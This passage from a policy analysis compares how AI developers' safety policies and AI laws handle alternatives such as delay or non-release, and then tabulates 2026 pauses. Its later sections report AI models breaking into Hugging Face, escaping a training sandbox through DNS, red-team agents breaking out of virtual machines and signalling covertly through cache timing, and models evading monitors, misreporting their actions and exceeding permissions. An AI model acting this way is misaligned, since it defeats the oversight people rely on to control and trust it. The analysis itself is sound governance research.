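Critics of broad duties to consider alternatives say these duties slow everything down. In 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality expected agencies to finish most environmental impact statements within 12 months. Saren reports that the Council later found they took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six. Statements for highway projects averaged over seven years. Some statements run to thousands of pages because agencies want to protect themselves in court.

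European applicants have the same worry. Keller and Heckman, an American law firm that advises companies on chemicals law, told them that the lead chromate ruling held lessons on how to compile a robust application and also raised more fundamental questions. Applicants usually make an application more robust by making it longer.

Delays this long would make the duty useless for AI. Developers often replace a frontier model within a year, so the assessment would come out after the model had been retired.

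Defenders of the duty can answer that these figures cover the whole environmental review, not just the alternatives, so they don't show how much time a longer list of alternatives adds. The Council also published them while it was arguing for faster reviews. The *Morton* judges asked only for enough information to permit a reasoned choice, and Saren notes that courts care more about clarity and sound analysis than about length. Agencies write long statements because they fear lawsuits. If nobody can challenge a developer's safety case in court, the developer has less reason to pad it, but also less reason to write it well.

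The harm from delay also depends on what the applicant may do in the meantime. In *Morton*, the court let the Interior Department collect bids for the leases but not open them, so the oil companies had to wait. In Europe, a company that applies in time can usually carry on until the Commission decides. DCC Maastricht applied in 2013, and after the annulment the European Commission (2022) had to decide on the same application again. Throughout that time, the company could legally keep selling the pigments for at least some uses.

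Sweden's victory could have loosened the controls on the pigments. The annulled authorisation had capped annual sales at 2,100 tonnes of yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of red, and had set expiry dates. Without it, the company could have sold the pigments under the transitional rules, with no caps. The Court of Justice therefore kept the annulled decision in effect until the Commission replaced it.

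Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide* (2023) reported a similar case, in which the Court annulled an authorisation for chromium trioxide, another hazardous substance, at the European Parliament's request. The Court gave the European Commission a year to replace the authorisation, but the Commission missed the deadline.

Each month of review benefits a developer that can keep selling its model and hurts one that has to wait. Anyone who designs a duty to compare options for AI will have to decide whether sales can continue during review, and that decision may matter more than the number of options developers must compare.

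### Developers who need nobody's permission

None of this law covers most AI developers' decisions about releasing a model, because a developer can usually release one without applying to anyone. NEPA binds federal agencies and affects a private project only when the project needs something like a federal permit or federal money. REACH binds companies that need an authorisation.

No official can reject an AI developer's safety case for a weak analysis of alternatives, so opponents have no approval or refusal to challenge in court. Sweden won its case because it had such a decision to challenge. Someone who thinks a developer wrongly left out the option of delaying can complain in public, but usually can't make the developer redo the comparison.

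The legal scholar Sonia Katyal has still tried to apply the method to algorithms. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in 2019) proposes that companies voluntarily write a "human impact statement" for their algorithms. It focuses on discrimination, for example by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The company would identify the groups its system might harm and check whether errors affect some of them more than others. It would then look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less, such as different data or a different target for the system to predict.

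Katyal borrows the next step from American environmental rules, through Andrew Selbst's work on predictive policing. The company would describe each alternative in enough detail for reviewers to compare their merits, then name the one it prefers and explain why. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the American regulation behind this step, among others, in 2025. Katyal would also separate the people who build the algorithm from those responsible for compliance, a division modeled on European data protection law.

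A lender that followed Katyal's plan might compare three versions of its credit model and publish its reasons for choosing one. A safety case with a proper list of options would look similar. But her alternatives are all ways of building the system, and her criteria don't mention leaving it unbuilt or unused. American environmental law requires agencies to consider doing nothing. Her plan therefore drops a required option, and it is the one AI developers are most likely to leave out themselves.

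She also prefers a commitment to fairness over a purely procedural duty, because a company could complete every step of an assessment and change nothing. European data protection law already requires private companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data, but critics point out that the companies don't have to publish the assessments or let outside researchers review them.

Katyal admits that a thorough statement may cost too much or take too long, and that self-interest may shape what the company writes. She therefore wants the law to encourage and protect employees who come forward with what they know.

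## What developers' policies and AI laws require

AI developers can usually release a model without anyone's permission, so most of their obligations to consider alternatives come from policies they wrote themselves, though a few recent laws add others. The main questions about each policy or law are which options the developer must assess, whether withholding the model is one of them, and what allows the developer to leave an option out.

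### Anthropic's two columns

While Anthropic still promised to hold back dangerous models that lacked adequate safeguards, no one had to compare pausing with other options, because the promise already required a pause.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry at four levels of danger. In shortened form:

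| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the present protections or better ones, including classifiers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires the second-highest of RAND's five security levels |
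| Sabotage an organisation that relies on them heavily | Publish evidence on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that they won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate research, starting with AI research | Security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review | Strong arguments about attackers backed by leading states, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

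Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the standard it recommends for the industry on known weapons and on sabotage. The gap between its own plan and that standard is widest for automated research. The standard concerns results, while the plan is mostly a list of projects, such as exploring unusual ways to keep out the best-funded attackers. Anthropic could finish every project and still be unable to show that its models are safe from those attackers.

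Almost everything in both columns is a mitigation. Anthropic's plan mentions access controls, but these let trusted users bypass some of the classifiers, so they don't narrow the release. Neither column lists a delay, a smaller training run or a decision not to release. A developer that couldn't make the strong argument would presumably have to hold back, but readers have to infer this.

Anthropic used to list the controls it would need at each future level of capability. It now thinks such lists are too rigid and prefers to specify what the developer must argue. That makes the industry column very close to a request for safety cases that meet an absolute standard.

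Anthropic lists its own nonbinding goals in a separate roadmap. One goal was to launch the security projects. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

### What Anthropic's risk reports must contain

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. The report must describe the catastrophic risks Anthropic considered, its evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks.

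No item covers the options the developer rejected, and the risk-benefit determination doesn't make up for that omission. In the invented biology example, every option except not releasing the model would pass, even open release, which brings 100 units of benefit and 10 of harm. If the developer subtracted harm and cost from benefit, open release would come first with 90, ahead of the current filter with 86 and the three-month delay with 69. A developer that says its proposal's benefits justify the risks has compared the proposal with not releasing the model, but hasn't explained why it chose the current filter over the delay.

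Anthropic does have to disclose something close to a rejected option. For each type of danger, it must discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold in its industry table and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard the table recommends. If it doesn't, readers learn that a stricter option exists. But Anthropic doesn't have to say what meeting the standard would cost, how long it would take, or how much risk it would remove.

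The timing of the reports also makes it harder to influence a decision, because Anthropic doesn't publish one with each release. It has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Staff may have been using the model for weeks by then, so it would be too late for an outsider to suggest waiting.

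Anthropic must also review the internal deployments it approved between reports and say whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This review would be a good place to name the alternatives, since some are easier to judge in hindsight.

Anthropic must disclose more if it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and set out the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing further. It must also describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Discussing the benefits comes close to considering a pause, because Anthropic has to include the case for continuing at all.

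Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Considering a joint option would test whether those risks are unavoidable. In the example of developers A and B, each can truthfully report that pausing alone would lower the risk by only 1 percentage point, and each can treat the rest as unavoidable. Yet a joint pause would lower it by 8 points, so 6 points of avoidable risk appear in neither report.

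Anthropic has partly guarded against this. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small compared with everyone else's, so a reader would see the full 10 percent risk if both proceed. But Anthropic doesn't have to estimate what a joint pause could achieve, and the reader would need that estimate to see the 8 points.

### When Anthropic has to wait

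In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes three situations in which it would do more than its basic plan. Two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, the cause is probably automation, and the speedup seems likely to continue. The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to delay models below this threshold, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

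In one situation, Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It then needs a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and must delay until it has that argument or no longer believes its lead is significant. If Anthropic were five months ahead and needed eight months to finish its safeguards, it would have to wait while its lead remained significant, perhaps for three or four months. After that, it could go ahead with unfinished safeguards without breaking this promise.

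In another situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make strong arguments for safety. Anthropic then has to reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do, and delay until it can. This promise is the closest Anthropic comes to a conditional commitment, and it depends on how much Anthropic can see of what its competitors are doing. The company admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

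Anthropic's remaining promise is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could introduce it at comparable or lower cost. This resembles the British rule that operators must follow relevant good practice, and it has the same advantage, because Anthropic can hardly claim that nobody knows how to build a safeguard that a competitor already uses.

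But the promise depends on how Anthropic's cost compares with the rival's, while ALARP depends on how the cost compares with the benefit. Suppose a rival spends £2 million on a filter that would cost Anthropic £6 million because its systems work differently. The promise wouldn't require Anthropic to match it, however much harm the filter would prevent. Under ALARP with a factor of 10, Anthropic would have to build the filter if it prevented more than £600,000 worth of harm. The promise also doesn't cover safeguards that no competitor has tried. And Anthropic says it won't necessarily delay development or deployment to catch up, so the promise doesn't require restraint in the one situation that could arise with today's models.

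### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High level. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, while still in development, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. If these safeguards fall short, OpenAI has to improve them and may have to stop training while it does.

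OpenAI's framework mostly requires staff to consider safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group recommends their "level and type", and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's reports on safeguards cover the measures in place and how well they work. Under this process, delay results from missing safeguards, and nobody has to assess it as an alternative to safeguards that already pass.

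When OpenAI announced this framework in 2025, it also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the danger had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards would have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

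Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60. Attackers will probably use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 70 would add little risk. That may well be true, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far others can weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's clause can only lower its standard, unlike Anthropic's promise to match good safeguards, which can only raise Anthropic's. The best feature of the clause is the public acknowledgement, because it gives outsiders a chance to dispute the claim.

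OpenAI is changing these rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, it promised to revise the framework, saying it needed an approach that extends beyond it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. A Critical model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

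### OpenAI's newer rules for training

Under the more specific rules in its August announcement, OpenAI must continuously monitor reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The requirement covers training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

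If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This is the clearest duty of restraint in any of the companies' texts. OpenAI has made pausing the default when staff are unsure, so they don't have to estimate the losses from stopping or prove that the danger is real. Such a strict rule is practical because stopping one training job for an afternoon causes far smaller losses than postponing a product for three months, and the team can restart the same day if the alarm is false.

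A rule like this also depends on being able to stop quickly. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic had stopped preparing to pause. OpenAI's Control Room is an example of such preparation, at least for pauses that last hours.

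On September 28, OpenAI said developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually be good enough to count as a safety case. Its first guidelines come under three headings: technical safeguards, operations, and investigations of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. None of these headings concerns a comparison with other courses of action. But the proposal does include stopping as an alternative, because a run without adequate documentation shouldn't continue.

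OpenAI also reviews a model's safety before each move from research to staff to customers. According to the headings in its November account, the main defence during research is containment in sandboxes (sealed-off computer systems). During internal use, it is alignment testing and close monitoring. After release, it is protection against both misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

When developers deploy a model in stages, one obvious alternative to the next stage is to keep the model where it is if it fails its review. But the earlier stage can be less safe than it looks. OpenAI's staff can connect an internally deployed model to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, so the risk rises before any customer uses it. A safety case that treated internal use as harmless would leave out this risk.

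### Google DeepMind and the other companies

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works much like OpenAI's framework. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigation. When a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The case must show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. In 2025, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

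That is also an absolute limit. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Anthropic made much the same point in a separate column a year later.

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with specialist teams that try to get past a model's safeguards. Such tests can show that a filter fails, but not how much safer the model would be with a filter that nobody has built yet.

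The broadest comparison of company policies, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025), graded twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

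Two of the gaps they found in nearly all the frameworks affect how developers consider alternatives. Companies generally didn't say in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, so it is hard to tell when a proposal has failed and the developer has to look for another. They generally didn't specify the capabilities at which they would pause development either, so a developer can keep adding safeguards and testing again for as long as it likes.

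The grades assess written policies, and a company with a vague policy may still behave carefully. They are also partly out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The new version would probably score no better on pausing, because Anthropic removed its main commitment to pause. Judging by the 52 percent figure, AI companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another.

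### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

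The code's safety and security chapter lists possible mitigations. They include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and staging access, for instance by admitting only vetted users at first or by holding back the model's weights. A signatory only has to use the mitigations that are appropriate to the risk, so it has to consider several kinds of safeguard and at least one kind of narrower release.

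The code's rule on going ahead is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy. A signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must first address the risks and assess them again. The code explicitly lists withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model as ways to do this, along with adding safeguards.

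Under the code, alternatives come up only after a proposal has failed, and the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Its report to the EU's AI Office must justify its judgement that the risk is acceptable, describe its safety margin, and say under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. The code doesn't require the developer to list the options it rejected.

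If a developer claims that its safeguards are appropriate, a regulator could still reasonably ask which others it considered. The code would help officials ask this, since signatories have to document their assessments and send reports to the AI Office. It is hard to predict whether officials will ask such questions, because they only gained the power to enforce these parts of the law in August 2026.

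### American states

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In it, a developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews whether they are adequate when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment.

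California's law requires developers to disclose how they review their mitigations, but it lets them choose which alternatives to consider. A developer that explained its review process would comply even if the review never considered a delay. Developers must also describe how far they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. The main sanction is for developers that break their own published rules or make false statements about catastrophic risk. This gives developers a reason not to promise to compare every serious option, because they could be fined for missing one.

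New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would probably have had to consider alternatives, because they can hardly judge whether a risk was reasonable without asking what the developer could have done about it. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

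Developers have responded to these laws with separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the European code, and it describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both. The May document covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models. Anthropic says it keeps its policy focused on the most important measures and deals with extra legal requirements elsewhere.

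In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers can specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game, and he points out that Anthropic has written one framework for California and kept another "for real". A requirement to list alternatives would have the same problem. Any company can list three bad options and one good one, and an official who knows less about the model than the company may not notice.

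### The proposals of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed rules for slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describe its five principles in more detail:

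- Developers would assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, as well as before selling them.
- Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
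- Regulators could stop the training or release of a model above a capability threshold if its safeguards didn't match.

Unlike the other policies and laws here, the waiting period would require every developer to delay, rather than just consider delaying, so nobody would need to compare options, and a careful American company wouldn't lose ground to a careless one by waiting. This makes the rule simple and fairly easy to check, but also crude, because a model that needed two weeks of extra work would wait the same two or three months as one that needed a year.

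Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. According to La Nación, it now waits 14 days after training each new model before using it for research into the next model's capabilities.

Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could block a model by rejecting the developer's safety case, but only if the risk was unacceptable. If Congress also wanted the agency to consider whether a safer option was practicable, as British regulators do, it would have to write that into the law.

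Amodei rules out in advance the option of stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These reasons explain why a pause would be undesirable, but they don't show that it is infeasible unless Amodei assumes that authoritarian states would refuse to join.

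Mowshowitz wants Amodei to separate the two claims by saying whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would oppose even that, Mowshowitz thinks he should say that his other two reasons are enough. The request is fair, because someone who thinks a joint pause would be good but unavailable has a reason to work on verification and treaties, unlike someone who thinks it would be bad.

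Amodei also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws. In a liability case, alternatives are considered after the harm has occurred. In many American states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective usually has to show that the maker could have chosen a reasonable alternative. If courts applied this rule to an AI model, a victim's lawyers might argue that the developer could have used the stronger filter.

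The prospect of such a lawsuit gives developers a reason to look for safer options but also a reason not to write them down, because the victim's lawyers would ask for any safety case that listed rejected options. A law that required such a list would have to deal with this problem, perhaps by limiting how lawyers could use the list in court.

OpenAI's proposal, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the limits as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. People Matters reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* that developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

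OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and OpenAI considers it the best proxy it has for a model's intelligence. Perplexity is convenient because every developer can calculate it, but developers would have to use the same texts and count words in the same way to compare results.

Altman and Brockman's argument for limits goes further than a normal safety case. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI thinks that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, past some point no mitigation would be enough, and a developer could only delay, train a weaker model or stop. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity lose control over its own future, and it wants every leading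 laboratory to be willing to make the same commitment. This makes not training a model an alternative more explicitly than any policy does, although OpenAI hasn't said who would decide when that point had been reached.

Both companies want shared rules, so they are asking governments or rivals to make available options that they say they can't adopt alone. In another policy statement, OpenAI promises to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams. Developers would then not have to compare the banned models with alternatives.

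### The texts compared

The table covers only what each text requires or proposes.

| Text | Which options must the developer assess? | Is holding back among them? | What excuses leaving an option out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Its own model and safeguards; rivals' too, if it relies on marginal risk | A duty to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models | No duty to list rejected options |
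| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for High and Critical models | Yes, while safeguards are insufficient | Sufficient safeguards; weaker safeguards at a rival can lower the requirement |
| OpenAI's 2026 training rules | The run it wants to continue | Yes, after an unresolved alarm or without adequate documents | A conclusive finding that the alarm is false |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | The proposed release and some internal uses | Yes, if the safety case fails | Risk at a manageable level |
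| European code | Appropriate safeguards, possibly including staged access | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Risk that the developer judges acceptable |
| California's law | Whatever the developer's own framework covers | Only if the framework includes it | The developer's choice of framework |
| Amodei's proposal | The model, before training and deployment | A fixed wait, and an agency's power to block | Risk that the agency accepts |
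| OpenAI's proposal | Safeguards at each threshold | Yes, until the safeguards are sufficient | Sufficient safeguards |

None of these texts requires a developer to compare its proposal with a narrower release, a delay and no release, and explain its choice. Most provide for these alternatives only when the proposal fails.

Developers' policies and AI laws are evidence of what developers must do, but developers can do more or less than that. Amodei says, for example, that Anthropic delayed training its next model even though no safety incident had forced it to.

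## What developers did in 2026 when they held back a model or a training run

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly delayed, restricted, paused or cancelled work on their models, and the US government once forced Anthropic to suspend a model it had released. The table lists nine cases. They are probably not a representative sample, since a developer that considers a pause and decides against it has little reason to announce that.

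| Date | Option taken | Trigger | Alternatives named | Reported cost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos, with a restricted release in April | Its skill at finding software flaws | None reported | Part of a lead of several months | The hold ended in June |
| June 12–July 1 | Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 on government orders | Officials' security fears | None reported | No figure | Anthropic restored access |
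| By July | OpenAI pauses staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed | None reported | No figure | Limited access resumed under new controls |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, and its largest run until August 28 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face; Astra's cyber abilities | None | "Great cost and delays"; about 20% more computing for monitored inference | Training resumed |
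| Summer | Anthropic pauses some training and new product features | Unauthorised actions by Claude | None reported | About 150 product engineers moved | Teams return once they meet security criteria |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra but limits its strongest cyber features to a few testers | Critical cyber abilities | None | Interruptions to legitimate work; more computing | OpenAI plans wider access for defenders |
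| September 20–October 1 | OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model got out of its closed environment | Complete isolation from outside networks | A competitive cost, no figure | Training resumed |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and exceeding its permissions | None reported | No figure | OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model |
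| November–January | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | No incident; a higher safety standard | Stopping or pausing AI development | More than 100 staff moved | Anthropic may extend the delay |

Developers named a rejected option in only two of these cases, and both times they called it infeasible. In the other cases, they mostly described what they did and why, without comparing it with a longer pause or a narrower release. No developer gave a cost in monetary terms.

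### Who may use the model, and how it behaves

The danger with Mythos was misuse by other people. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Both the software's maintainers and its attackers want to know about such flaws, so it made sense for Anthropic to choose who got the model.

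In a post on X quoted in TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. At about four months, this restriction is the longest in the table and the only one for which a developer has estimated how much ground it lost to rivals. Some users had the model from April, so the restriction was only partial.

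The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior. Mowshowitz reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Vetting users wouldn't have helped much, since even a fully trustworthy hospital would still have received a model that misreported its own actions.

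OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so it didn't lose all its work. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If he is right, the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a model its customers would have liked.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to another model, which was trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Limited use by staff had revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company turned those failures into new tests. In one case, IT Brief New Zealand reported, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. When OpenAI restored limited access,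 it started with conservative controls and adjusted them later.

### OpenAI's pause in July and August

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week later, according to Fortune (2026). On July 20, it shut down the service that ran code for models in training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company didn't reply when reporters asked when the two weeks had begun, Shepparton News reported.

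The second pause came on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that fell short of the company's new security controls. OpenAI had less choice about this pause than about the first. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

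OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. Four days later, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The only overhead OpenAI has expressed as a percentage is from monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the inference it covers (the computing a model uses to produce its output). OpenAI says this overhead varies substantially between jobs. The percentage doesn't apply to the rest of the training budget, and it excludes engineers' time and any work that was paused.

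OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's chip allocation changed after August 7. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

By these percentages, if OpenAI had started with 1,000 chips, about 255 would have been used for Astra-class models before the restrictions and 104 afterwards. The number used for other models would have risen from 745 to 873, so the total would have fallen only to 977. OpenAI thinks this is consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models, and says its staff have described doing so.

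The restrictions could still have reduced risk. If work on Astra-class models is three times as dangerous per chip as work on the others, the total risk from this work would have fallen by about 22 percent, compared with 30 percent if the freed chips had stood idle. If all the work was equally dangerous per chip, the total would have fallen by only 2 percent. OpenAI published figures on chips but not on danger, so outsiders can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

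The 59.2 percent is also measured from an unusual starting point, because between July 20 and August 6 OpenAI used most of its Astra-class computing in these experiments to test safety and security improvements. The restrictions may therefore have interrupted safety work as well as progress towards a more powerful model. OpenAI tried to limit the disruption by moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first.

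OpenAI may have missed an easier option before any of this happened. It tested the safeguards it had been using for customers in July and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, it could have applied more of them to its internal tests. Testing a model's hacking ability may require switching off refusals, but the monitoring can probably stay on. OpenAI had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor every run that used tools.

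OpenAI began selling Astra widely on September 3 but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities, which worried it most. A small group of testers got these abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got tighter safeguards, which OpenAI expected to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

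OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all tool use by outside customers at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to, so the monitoring probably provides less protection than it would have with the older model.

OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. This may be the closest a developer has come to permanently giving up a finished model, but OpenAI hasn't named the model, so outsiders can't judge what the company lost.

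### Training without the live internet

OpenAI's frontier models no longer have live internet access during training. Instead, they practise browsing, searching and using applications in what the company calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages. This offline world must have existed before September 20, because OpenAI says a model found a way out of it that day, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The model had exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Some news reports in October traced the decision to end live access to this escape, and others to the July attack on Hugging Face.

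OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and set teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, to look for other ways out. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text models process, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. They found previously unknown software flaws and broke out of virtual machines, which are supposed to isolate them from the computer they run on. They also communicated with each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

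OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed what they had found and resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, ending the pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. When OpenAI cited the pause in its November proposal, TechCrunch asked whether it was still going on, according to InfoCom.

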